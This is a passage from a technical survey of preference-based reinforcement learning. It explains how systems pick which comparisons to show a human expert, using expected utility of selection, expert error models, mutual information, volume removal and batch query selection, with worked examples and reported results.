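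Before choosing a query, the system removes every tree that another tree *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The remaining trees form the *Pareto frontier*. Suppose one tree earns 450 points with a depth of 3, another earns 450 with a depth of 6, and a third earns 490 with a depth of 6. Anyone who likes high rewards and shallow trees will prefer the first to the second, so asking the user to compare those two would waste a query. Comparing the first and third shows whether the user would give up 40 points for a shallower tree.

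The filter works only if the designer knows which direction is better for each feature. It could not have helped with the cleaning robot, because the system has to find out whether the expert likes or dislikes the third state. *PASTEL* also starts from a policy trained on a known reward, so it can learn how someone weighs reward against simplicity but can't replace a missing reward function.

Milani and colleagues tested the method with 20 queries on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and with 40 queries on PotholeWorld, a simple driving task. They simulated 35 experts with different weights and removed one part of the method at a time. A score of 1 corresponds to the best tree the evolutionary algorithm found when given the expert's true weights.

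| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| New trees only after the last query | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random choice of queries | 0.971 | 0.988 |

The timing of new trees mattered a lot in PotholeWorld. The initial trees covered the good policies poorly, so a system that created new ones only at the end used all 40 queries to compare mediocre options. It did even worse than the version that never created any, probably because the evolutionary algorithm was optimising a poor utility estimate. In CartPole, the initial trees were varied enough for the system to learn the expert's weights, but it still needed new trees to perform well under them.

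Choosing queries at random made almost no difference in either task, although those queries still came from a pool that the system kept improving and filtering. Generating new trees takes a modest amount of time here. A run with 20 queries took about five minutes, compared with one minute for a simpler method that compares a current favourite with random challengers. However, both tasks are small, and a robot that has to run every candidate in the real world would need far longer.

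## Choosing the policy with the highest expected value after the answer

The system must still choose which run from the varied candidate pool to show next. The 2011 method added a novelty bonus to each candidate's estimated utility, but left open how much weight to give novelty. APRIL replaced this sum with a single quantity, the *expected utility of selection*, which is the utility of whichever option the expert picks, averaged over the learner's uncertainty about what she wants. The idea comes from research on recommender systems.

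### Recommending and asking at the same time

When an online shop shows a customer three cameras, it is both recommending them and asking a question, because she may buy one and her choice gives the shop information about her taste. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under very general assumptions, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. This is not obvious, because the three cameras most likely to please her might seem too similar for her choice to reveal much.

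As a recommendation, a set is worth the utility of the option the customer picks from it. If she always picks the one she likes best, the expected utility of selection of a set S is

$$\text{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{x \in S} U_w(x)\right]$$

Here each U_w is a hypothesis about her utility function, and the average covers all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior.

As a question, the set is worth what the shop can do with the answer. After each possible answer, the shop would update its posterior and look for the best single product in its whole catalogue, which may be one it hasn't shown her. The average utility of that product is the *expected posterior utility*:

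$$\text{EPU}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x \text{ picked}) \, \max_{y} \, \mathbb{E}\left[U(y) \mid x \text{ picked}\right]$$

The *expected value of information* is this amount minus the expected utility of the best product the shop could recommend without asking. Since the subtracted term is the same for every question, both measures rank questions the same way.

Suppose a robot's incumbent policy is worth 5 under each of four equally likely hypotheses about the expert's utility, and the system can show her one of two challengers, X or Y.

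| Run | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 | Mean | EUS with the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| X | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.05 | 5.1 |
| Y | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.25 | 6.0 |

A greedy system shows the expert X, which has the highest mean. A system that uses the expected utility of selection shows Y. Under the first of the four hypotheses, Y is worth 9, which is 4 more than the incumbent. Under the other three, Y is worse than the incumbent, so the expert keeps the incumbent, which is worth 5. The expected value after the expert's answer is therefore 6.0 if the system shows Y (the average of 9, 5, 5 and 5) and 5.1 if it shows X (the average of 5.2, 5.2, 5 and 5).

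For a challenger u and an incumbent u*, the formula can also take this form:

$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}[U(u^*)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; U(u) - U(u^*)\right)\right]$$

A challenger therefore scores well if it might be much better than the incumbent, no matter how bad it might otherwise be. If Y were worth −100 under the fourth hypothesis instead of 2, its score would still be 6.0. Ignoring the downside is reasonable when a bad run only wastes the expert's time, but not when the robot could injure someone during the demonstration.

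The criterion also differs from halving the version space. Either answer about X eliminates two of the four hypotheses, while an answer about Y will probably eliminate only one, so a learner designed only to narrow down the hypotheses would ask about X.

The same example shows why the best recommendation is also the best question. Suppose the system shows the incumbent and X. If the expert picks X, the first two hypotheses remain, and the best option is now Y, with an average of 6. If she picks the incumbent, the last two remain, and the incumbent is still the best option at 5. The expected posterior utility is therefore 5.5, which exceeds the expected utility of selection, 5.1, because the system can switch to Y after the answer.

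Replacing each option with the one that would be best after the expert picks it keeps the incumbent and swaps X for Y, giving a set with an expected utility of selection of 6.0. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, with error-free answers, this replacement always yields a set whose expected utility of selection is at least the expected posterior utility of the old set. No set's expected utility of selection exceeds its own expected posterior utility, since the system can always choose the option the expert picked. The two measures therefore have the same maximum, and a set that maximizes expected utility of selection also maximizes expected posterior utility. Without asking anything, the system would choose X, with an expected utility of 5.05, so the value of information is 0.95 for the question about Y and 0.45 for the question about X.

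This equivalence saves computing time, because the system doesn't have to search the whole catalogue again after every possible answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that with 506 products, an exact search took two weeks using expected posterior utility and two days using expected utility of selection. A shortcut called *query iteration*, which repeats the replacement step until the set stops changing, took 0.05 seconds but can stop at a set that isn't the best. A greedy shortcut took 0.93 seconds. It starts with the option that has the highest mean and then adds whichever option raises the expected utility of selection most.

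The greedy method has a guarantee because an option adds less to a larger set, a property called *submodularity*. In the example, X adds 0.1 to the incumbent alone but only 0.05 to the incumbent and Y together. When the query is a pair, answers are error-free and utilities are non-negative, the greedy choice achieves at least 75% of the best possible expected posterior utility. Here it picks X and then Y, which also gives 6.0. Showing the two options with the highest means, X and the incumbent, would give only 5.1 as a recommendation.

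These results apply only to choosing a single question. The best question to ask if the expert will answer once more may not be the best first question in a series of twenty. The equivalence is also weaker when the customer makes errors. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, show that it still holds if she picks each inferior option with the same small probability, as long as the shop may show fewer options than the maximum. If her errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best recommendation is only close to the best question, within a bound they calculate.

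### From products to policies

A robot's policies can't be listed the way a shop's products can, because they form a continuous space with dozens or hundreds of dimensions. The utility estimate also applies to a policy's behaviour, which the system can observe only by running the policy, whereas a product's attributes, such as price and weight, are known in advance. Akrour and colleagues therefore used an approximation in APRIL that scores each candidate policy in five steps.

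1. The system runs the policy several times, 11 in one experiment, and describes each run u by the share of time spent in each sensorimotor state.
2. Each run splits the version space into two parts. W⁺ contains the weight vectors that rank u above the incumbent u*, and W⁻ contains the rest.
3. The system fits a ranking support vector machine to all past rankings plus the imagined answer that u beats the incumbent. This produces the weights w⁺. A second fit with the opposite answer produces w⁻.
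4. It scores u with w⁺ and the incumbent with w⁻, multiplies each score by 1/F, and adds the results. F is the quantity that the support vector machine minimises, which combines the size of the weights with the price of any slack.
5. It averages this total over the policy's runs.

The policy with the highest average goes to the expert. As a formula, its score is

$$\text{AEUS}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\langle w^+, u \rangle}{F(w^+)} + \frac{\langle w^-, u^* \rangle}{F(w^-)}\right]$$

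The third and fourth steps stand in for an exact calculation:

$$\text{EUS}(u) = P(W^+)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(u) \mid W^+\right] + P(W^-)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(u^*) \mid W^-\right]$$

Averaging over each part is intractable, as it is for the whole version space, so APRIL uses the weights at the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the part. The support vector machine finds roughly this point.

Calculating the expected value also requires the probability of each part, since the two parts are rarely the same size. A small region has room only for a narrow margin. The support vector machine must then use large weights to keep the runs at least 1 apart, so F is large and 1/F is small.

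Suppose the cleaning robot's incumbent is A, and the expert has ranked A above B and B above C. The candidate is D, the run that cuts close to people. Without slack, if D wins, w⁺ = (5/3, −10/3, 5/3) and F = 8.3. If A wins, w⁻ = (20/3, 10/3, −10) and F = 77.8. 1/F is 0.12 in the first case and 0.013 in the second, so a win for D gets 90% of the total weight, compared with its exact share of 83% of the version space.

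This example also shows why APRIL needs no separate novelty bonus. A single best fit gives the third state a weight of 0, but w⁺ gives it 5/3. The score for D therefore includes what the new state might be worth if the expert likes it.

The approximation can also rank candidates in the wrong order. The two values of 1/F in the published formula don't add up to 1, so a candidate can gain simply from having a larger total. For D, an exact average over all consistent weight vectors of length 1 gives 0.33. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the run in which the robot waits for people to pass, it gives 0.23. APRIL's formula reverses the order, giving D 0.28 and the waiting run 0.39. Dividing each score by the sum of its two 1/F values restores the order, with 2.09 for D and 1.26 for the waiting run. A robot would normally have far more than three states, so the example shows only that such reversals can happen.

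APRIL also lacks the guarantees of the exact criterion. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the quality of the approximation, the method's convergence and its robustness to errors for later work.

### Tests with an error-free expert

To check the approximation, Akrour and colleagues set up an artificial ranking problem. They drew a hidden weight vector at random and gave the system a fixed pool of 1,000 random points. In each round, the system selected a point, a simulated expert compared it with the best point so far, and the researchers recorded the true utility of the better of the two. They did this in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions and averaged the results over 101 runs.

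They compared APRIL's criterion with three alternatives. One estimated the expected utility of selection from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, another picked points at random, and the third picked the unused point with the largest single coordinate. Because the absolute values of each point's coordinates sum to 1, such a point lies far from the centre and tends to have very high or very low utility, so it is a gamble like Y.

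APRIL's criterion came close to the sampled estimate. The match got gradually worse as the number of dimensions grew, but the estimate also got worse, because 10,000 samples cover a larger space more thinly. In the early rounds, the largest-coordinate rule did surprisingly well with few dimensions but worse with many. Random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew. This matters for robots because their behavioural descriptions can have hundreds of dimensions, although their candidates are not random points.

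The two control problems tested the whole method. In the cancer problem, a simulated patient starts with a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity, and the policy chooses a drug dose for each of 12 months. Higher doses shrink the tumour but raise toxicity, and the patient may die at random. In the car problem, the simulated expert preferred the run that reached the top of the valley sooner or, if neither reached it, the run that came closer. The policies were neural networks with 397 weights for the cancer problem and 37 for the car problem. The results are again averages over 101 runs, and the simulated expert made no errors.

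APRIL took about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning in both problems. Inverse reinforcement learning solved the treatment problem faster than the car problem. Akrour and colleagues suggest this is because the expert treatment trajectory spends much of its time in the state with no tumour and no toxicity, which immediately gets the highest weight. The car's run ends at the top, so the top never appears in the run's description, and inverse reinforcement learning has to represent the goal indirectly, through negative weights on all the other states.

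They also tested CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that adjusts the network's weights directly. It didn't catch up in either problem within the rounds they ran. It did especially badly in the cancer problem when they added random variation to the patient's response.

The experiments on the two control problems don't show how much the selection criterion contributed, because neither compares APRIL with the 2011 method or with a version of APRIL that picks its next policy at random.

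### Allowing for the expert's mistakes

APRIL treats every answer as correct. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that this assumption failed when they moved to a physical robot. The expert sometimes made mistakes, and sometimes had no preference because both runs were equally useless.

They replaced the version space with a posterior, using a model in which the expert's accuracy depends on the utility gap z between the two runs and on a threshold δ. If the gap is at least δ, she always picks the better run. If it is smaller, she picks u over v with probability

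$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}$$

With a gap of half the threshold, for example, she is right 75% of the time. The system doesn't know δ. If it assumed the same δ for every answer, one unusually large mistake could prevent it from recognising an otherwise consistent expert. It therefore allows a different δ each time, anywhere between 0 and an upper limit M with equal probability. Averaging over these values gives, for gaps smaller than M,

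$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

If M is 1, the expert answers correctly about 67% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 92% when it is 0.5. A mistaken answer makes her true utility function less probable but doesn't rule it out unless the gap was at least M. Separate thresholds also allow her to change her mind during training, but they slow learning when she is consistent.

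Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, used this model in a method called Interactive Bayesian Policy Search. They proved that the expert's possible mistakes reduce the expected utility of selection by at most about M/19.6. The expected loss in a comparison is the utility gap multiplied by the chance that the expert picks the worse run. It is small when the gap is small, even though mistakes are common, and also when the gap is large, because mistakes are rare. The loss is largest, at about 0.05M, when the gap is about 0.28M and the expert errs 18% of the time. The system can therefore choose its query as if the expert made no mistakes, and account for them only when it updates the posterior.

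The method keeps the incumbent as one of the two options, so the expert has to watch only one new run per query and the system has to search for only one new policy. But the best pair may not include the incumbent. Akrour and colleagues argue that the loss should be small because the greedy pair, which has the 75% guarantee, starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, and the incumbent's expected utility is usually high. However, it may not be the highest, as in the earlier example where X has a higher mean, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to pairs that include the incumbent.

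Interactive Bayesian Policy Search finds its challenger by a form of query iteration. It draws one utility function from the posterior and uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. It then averages all the utility functions that rank this policy above the incumbent, weighted by their probability, and finds the best policy for that average. In the example, if it draws the second hypothesis first, the best policy is X. Only the first two hypotheses favour X over the incumbent. Under their average, Y is worth 6 and X is worth 5.2, so the search moves to Y.

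No step of the search lowers the expected utility of selection, but the search can stop at a challenger that is only a local optimum. The system therefore starts it from many different draws, 50 in the robot trials. The system represents the posterior by a large sample of weight vectors, so it doesn't need the two support vector machines or the 1/F weights.

### Trials on a small robot

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine with a camera. It had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on, a simplified version of docking. The researchers divided what the camera could see into 16 states by hand, based on the distance and direction of the lights, with one state for no lights in view. They also supplied a model of how each of five actions changes the state. After each 80-step run, the expert activated the robot's front sensors if the run was better than the incumbent and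 its back sensors if it was worse.

In all five trials, the learned policy reached the goal after five answers. In one trial, the expert's third answer was a mistake. It gave the state with no lights in view the highest weight, which made the policy go wrong, but the system recovered after the next answer.

*On-board Robot Interactive Training* also lets the user give a third answer, through the side sensors, when neither run is better. The system treats this answer as two contradictory rankings, one in each direction. Together, they raise the probability of utility functions that score the two runs equally. The user therefore doesn't have to invent a preference between two bad runs.

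The trials show that the approach can work on a physical robot, but not how reliable it is. The researchers themselves acted as the experts, and they describe the task as easy because the robot could reach the goal without losing sight of the lights. In the same paper's simulated grid with 25 states, where half the robot's attempted moves failed, only 75% of 41 runs had learned to reach the target after 60 answers.

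In the grid experiment, the robot spent more of its time near the target after about 15 to 30 answers, but it later went back to exploring the rest of the grid. The simulated expert preferred runs that reached the target early, whether or not the robot stayed there. Akrour and colleagues suspect that this caused the excessive exploration, and conclude that the expert must be able to distinguish good runs from very good ones. They also blame the small sample of weight vectors, which represented the posterior poorly.

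### How distrust can increase errors

A system that allows for mistakes also needs an assumption about how common they are. Akrour and colleagues studied this assumption in another version of the grid problem. They gave the simulated expert one error limit, M_E, and had the system assume another, M_A. With a larger M_E, she can make mistakes at larger utility gaps. The system treats her answers as less reliable when M_A is larger. They tested values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, with M_A never below M_E, and averaged the results over 21 runs.

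Learning speed depended most on the expert's actual competence. For example, the system learned faster when M_E was 1/4 and M_A was 1 than when both were 1/2. Surprisingly, distrust also affected the expert's answers. With M_E fixed at 1/4, she made more mistakes when the system assumed a limit of 1 than when it assumed the correct one.

The expert's error rate depends on the runs she compares. A system that overestimates this rate changes its posterior less after each answer, so it takes longer to find good policies and its next queries are less informative. The expert then has to compare more runs of similar utility, where she is more likely to be wrong. A system that estimates her error rate appropriately soon shows her runs that differ more clearly, which makes her answers more accurate and its next queries more informative.

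M_A was never below M_E, so the experiment does not show what happens when the system trusts the expert too much. The system would then treat answers she could plausibly get wrong as certain, and a single mistake could rule out her true utility function. The results therefore support estimating her competence accurately rather than trusting her as much as possible.

The expert makes most of her mistakes in the first few queries, because the early runs are usually all poor and hard to tell apart. Those mistakes lead to a poor utility estimate, which leads to uninformative queries.

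*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) applied the same criterion and error model to a wider range of tasks. It presents the approach as a way of programming in which the user only compares solutions. The number of answers varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Runs averaged | Approximate answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target in a 25-state grid | 21 | 30 |
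| Balancing a pole on a cart | 48 | 2 |
| Keeping a bicycle upright | 21 | 15 |
| Moving a Nao humanoid robot to a target posture, 13 states | 5 | 10 |
| The same with 20 states and a longer route to the target | 5 | 24 |

Learning the grid task took longer than learning to balance the pole, partly because the grid's behavioural description includes the time spent in each state but not which states are next to each other. The learner therefore can't infer anything about a square's neighbours from an answer about that square. The pole's description used nine overlapping regions of angle and speed, and the region closest to the balanced position soon received the highest weight.

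Akrour and colleagues compare these figures with about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle in the work of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. This was not a controlled comparison. Wilson's team learned a distribution over policy parameters, and for the bicycle there were about five times as many of these as utility weights. They also showed the expert short clips, whereas a run here could last 3,000 time steps for the pole and 30,000 for the bicycle, so fewer answers don't necessarily take less of the expert's time. For the pole, the system here also had a model of the environment estimated from 33,000 recorded transitions. Collecting these required no work from the expert but would take time on a real machine.

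The criterion is harder to use with deep neural networks because finding each challenger means solving a new reinforcement learning problem. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) describes deep reinforcement learning as slow and sometimes unreliable. Most deep methods therefore draw their queries from stored runs. He estimates that these methods need more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that actively generated their queries, and he considers this unrealistic for a single user.

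## Choosing the most informative comparison

The expected utility of selection rates a question by how good the expert's pick is likely to be. A developer who instead wants to learn the utility function itself, for example to reuse it on another robot, can rate each question by how much its answer is likely to reveal about that function.

### The information in an answer

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit if both replies were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was already more likely. When one reply has probability p, the uncertainty about the answer is its *entropy*:

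$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In the earlier example, the incumbent was worth 5 under each of four equally likely hypotheses. X was worth 5.2 under the first two hypotheses and 4.9 under the others, and Y was worth 9, 3, 3 and 2. If the expert makes no errors, she picks X over the incumbent under two of the four hypotheses, so her answer gives H(1/2) = 1 bit of information. She picks Y over the incumbent under only one hypothesis, so that answer gives H(1/4) = 0.81 bits. A learner that chooses the comparison with the most information therefore shows her X.

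But that assumes she can always tell 5.2 from 5. If she answers by the Bradley–Terry model with unit scale, the gaps in utility give these probabilities that she picks the challenger:

| Challenger | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
| Y | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.317 |

The answer about X is now close to a coin toss under every hypothesis. It is hard to predict, but mostly because the expert can hardly tell the runs apart, and her answer does little to show which hypothesis is true. *Mutual information* therefore subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her utility function w:

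$$I = H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\right) - \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[H(p_w)\right]$$

For X, the first term is H(0.512) = 0.9996. The second is the average of H(0.550) = 0.9928 and H(0.475) = 0.9982, which is 0.9955. The difference is about 0.004 bits. For Y, the first term is H(0.317) = 0.901. The four entropies in the second term are 0.130, 0.527, 0.527 and 0.275, which average 0.365, so the answer gives about 0.54 bits of information. The expert would have to answer more than 130 questions like the one about X to give as much information as one answer about Y.

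*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the best, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody watching the two movements could tell them apart.

### Two Bayesian criteria from 2012

Wilson and colleagues had already tried to avoid indistinguishable clips. Their system learns a *target policy*, the one the expert would like the robot to follow, and keeps a posterior over the possible targets. They assume that she prefers the clip closer to what the target policy would have done from the same starting state. If d(ξ) is the expected difference between clip ξ and the target's behaviour, added up over the time steps, then

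$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2) - d(\xi_1)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a larger σ means more errors.

The simpler criterion is *query by disagreement*. The system draws two policies from the posterior and a starting state, then simulates both policies from that state for a few steps. If the policies' clips differ on average by more than a threshold, it sends a pair of clips to the expert. Otherwise it tries another starting state, and after a fixed number of failures it uses the pair that differed most. The threshold is about 1.64σ. At that distance, if one of the policies were the target and nothing happened by chance, the expert would pick that policy's clip 95% of the time.

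The other criterion, *expected belief change*, generates a set of candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should move the posterior furthest:

$$\sum_{y} P(y) \int \left| P(\theta \mid D) - P(\theta \mid D, y) \right| d\theta$$

Here θ is a possible target policy, D is the set of answers so far, and y is the next answer. Applying the same formula to the four hypotheses, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities above, gives 0.07 for X and 0.67 for Y. Y scores higher, as it does with mutual information, because the answer to X is nearly random and so barely changes the posterior.

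Wilson and colleagues tested both criteria on four simulated control problems and compared them with random queries. For the random queries, the system drew its policies from the prior and ignored earlier answers. In Mountain Car, the problem of rocking a car out of a valley, the system needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Active selection also helped considerably in balancing a pole on a cart. In these two tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so random queries often showed clips that were hard to tell apart, and later queries resembled earlier ones.

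Active selection helped little in the other two tasks. In Acrobot, where a two-part robot swings up into a handstand, the learner found the target policy after only 25 answers to random queries, which left little room for improvement. In the bicycle task, the clips lasted 300 steps and always began with the bicycle nearly upright. Under these conditions, bad policies are easy to tell from good ones, and good ones are not rare. The gain from choosing queries therefore depends on how often a random pair would have been informative.

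Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation. Both criteria need a simulator and samples from the posterior. The simulated expert answered by the same rule that the learner assumed, so these tests do not show how well either criterion works with a person who judges clips differently.

### Disagreement among several networks

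Sampling from a posterior is difficult when the utility estimate is a deep neural network. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several networks on the expert's answers and chose the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. This method, called *ensemble disagreement*, requires only training a few extra networks.

The result depends on which predictions the system compares. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, count votes. If n₁ of M networks score the first clip higher and n₂ score the second higher, the disagreement is

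$$\frac{4\,n_1 n_2}{M^2}$$

This is 0 when the networks agree and 1 when they split evenly. With one network for each of the four hypotheses, comparing X with the incumbent scores 1 and comparing Y with it scores 0.75. Counting votes ignores the size of the utility gap, so it favours the near-copy X, as error-free bits do. The variance of the networks' predicted probabilities is 0.001 for X and 0.148 for Y, which ranks Y above X.

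Neither version can detect a gap in the sample if the networks have learned similar rewards, as they did in Driss and colleagues' experiments. Choosing queries by disagreement has also had mixed results in deep learning compared with choosing them at random.

### Volume removal and identical trajectories

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used a criterion called *volume removal*. When Bayes' rule updates the posterior after an answer, the total weight of the utility functions shrinks until the system rescales it to 1. The lost part is the volume removed. The criterion picks the question with the largest expected loss:

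$$1 - \sum_{q} \bar{P}(q)^2$$

where P̄(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the posterior.

Choosing the question that removes the most volume makes sense when answers are error-free, because each utility function either keeps its weight or loses all of it. An even split therefore eliminates half the version space. But suppose an error-prone expert has to choose between two identical trajectories. Every utility function gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer halves every function's weight. This removes half the volume, the most that any question with two options can remove, but rescaling the weights restores the previous posterior exactly.

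Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under volume removal, a set of identical trajectories is always among the best possible questions. In the example, a copy of the incumbent scores 0.5, X scores 0.4997, and Y scores 0.433. Mutual information gives the opposite order, with 0 for the copy, 0.004 for X, and 0.54 for Y. Her answer about the copy is completely unpredictable, but it would be just as unpredictable if the system knew her utility function, so the two terms in the mutual information cancel.

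Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. According to Bıyık and colleagues, this is because the search for a question usually stops at a local optimum, which tends to be more informative than a pair of identical runs. Mutual information doesn't depend on this luck, and it takes about the same amount of computation because both criteria average over the same sampled utility functions.

Neither criterion comes with a useful guarantee for choosing questions one at a time. The 2019 paper claimed one for mutual information, but *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) states that there is none. Such a guarantee requires that no question become more valuable as answers come in. Suppose the expert cares how fast the cleaning robot drives in only one of two rooms, and the system doesn't know which. A question about speed in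 one of the rooms is worth half a bit, since there is an even chance that she doesn't care and answers at random. Once another answer reveals that she cares about that room, the same question is worth a full bit. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only about the volume removed, which is a poor measure of how much the system has learned.

### Questions that people find easier

In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four tasks, including driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. For each task, they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and searched these for the one with the highest score. Across 100 randomly drawn utility functions, learning was faster with mutual information in all four tasks. The simulated experts also made fewer mistakes, particularly in the first few answers.

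A user study then compared the two criteria. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a physical Fetch robot arm. For each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 selected with each criterion, without knowing which criterion had been used. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the two options apart.

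People found the mutual-information questions easier than the volume-removal questions in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that they couldn't distinguish, and the difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of these two tasks, each person saw two trajectories, one optimised for the utility learned with each method. They preferred the trajectory based on the mutual-information questions (p < 0.05).

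This last result matters most, since easy questions are of little use if the system learns less from them. But the samples were small, and the researchers first had people rank the features in words to encourage consistent answers. Without that preparation, people might answer less consistently than the learner's model assumes.

Choosing questions by mutual information also requires an accurate model of the expert. If her choices were 30 times as sensitive to differences in utility, the answer about X would provide 0.85 bits and the answer about Y would provide 0.81, so the system should show X. A system that overestimates her sensitivity will therefore ask questions she can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues call this dependence on the model the main limitation of their approach and suggest learning the model separately for each person.

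Letting people answer "about equal" also helps. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, an expert with utilities R₁ and R₂ for the two runs gives the three answers with probabilities

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R_2 - R_1}}, \quad P_2 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R_1 - R_2}}, \quad P_{\text{equal}} = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P_1 P_2$$

where δ is the smallest difference she tends to notice. With δ = 1, she calls two identical runs about equal 46% of the time and picks each of them 27% of the time. The three answers are not equally likely, so identical runs no longer get the highest possible score from volume removal. The option improved volume removal considerably in the simulations, but mutual information still learned faster.

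A human demonstration can provide a better starting posterior. In simulations with volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues found that one simulated demonstration followed by 10 answers matched 30 answers alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 in an arm reaching task. Three demonstrations worked worse than one in the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give. In a separate study, 15 people taught the physical arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 queries. They preferred the second method (p < 0.05) but didn't find it significantly easier, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each query.

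The system can also use mutual information to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question has a positive score. Their proof that this is optimal treats the later questions as fixed in advance. If the system can adapt them to the answers, it may stop too soon, because an answer can make another question more valuable, as in the example with the two rooms.

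### Choosing several questions at once

A system can choose questions in batches so that the expert doesn't have to wait after every answer. But it can't just take the questions with the highest individual scores, because near-copies of the best question also score highly. With error-free answers, X and a near-copy of X each provide 1 bit, but together they still provide only 1 bit because the second answer repeats the first. X and Y together provide 1.5 bits, even though Y scores lower on its own, because their answers separate the first hypothesis from the second, and both from the remaining two.

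A *determinantal point process* is a way of drawing random sets whose members tend to differ from one another. In its simplest form here, each comparison is represented by the vector x of differences between its two runs. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of the matrix of inner products between its vectors. For two comparisons, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that their vectors span.

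Suppose three comparisons have the difference vectors (2, 0), (1.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). The first two are the longest but point in almost the same direction, so they span an area of only 0.2. The first and third span an area of 2. A determinantal point process chooses a pair with probability proportional to the square of its area, so it is 100 times as likely to choose the first and third as the first two. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Wang and colleagues, 2019) chooses batches this way, except that it searches for the most probable set instead of drawing one at random.

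*Optimal experimental design* reaches a similar result from statistics. It looks for the measurements that determine unknown weights most precisely. In the version called *D-optimal design*, the system maximises the determinant of V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, the matrix that also controls how widely posterior sampling varies its guesses. Adding a comparison x multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + x^\top V^{-1} x$$

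If V starts as the identity matrix, the comparison (2, 0) multiplies the determinant by 5, (1.9, 0.1) by 4.62, and (0, 1) by 2. A greedy system therefore chooses (2, 0) first. After that, repeating (2, 0) would multiply the determinant by only 1.8 and (1.9, 0.1) by 1.73, but (0, 1) would still multiply it by 2, so the system chooses (0, 1) next.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with posterior sampling.

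1. The system draws a utility function at random around its current estimate and trains a policy for it.
2. It records a run of this policy and a run of a reference policy, without asking the expert anything yet.
3. It repeats these steps until the recorded pairs would multiply the determinant by a set factor, 1 + C, if the expert compared them all.
4. It picks pairs greedily until they reach the same determinant, which often takes fewer comparisons than there are recorded pairs.
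5. The expert, or several people at once, answer the whole batch, and the system refits its estimate.

When λ is above 1, the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest achievable logarithm of the determinant. If we leave out logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds with d features grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{(1 + C)\,\kappa\, d^3\, T}$$

Waiting for a batch therefore worsens the bound by only a constant factor, and the number of batches grows logarithmically with T. The factor κ reflects how little can be learned from an answer when one run is far better than the other. For example, κ is about 150 if utilities can differ by up to 5.

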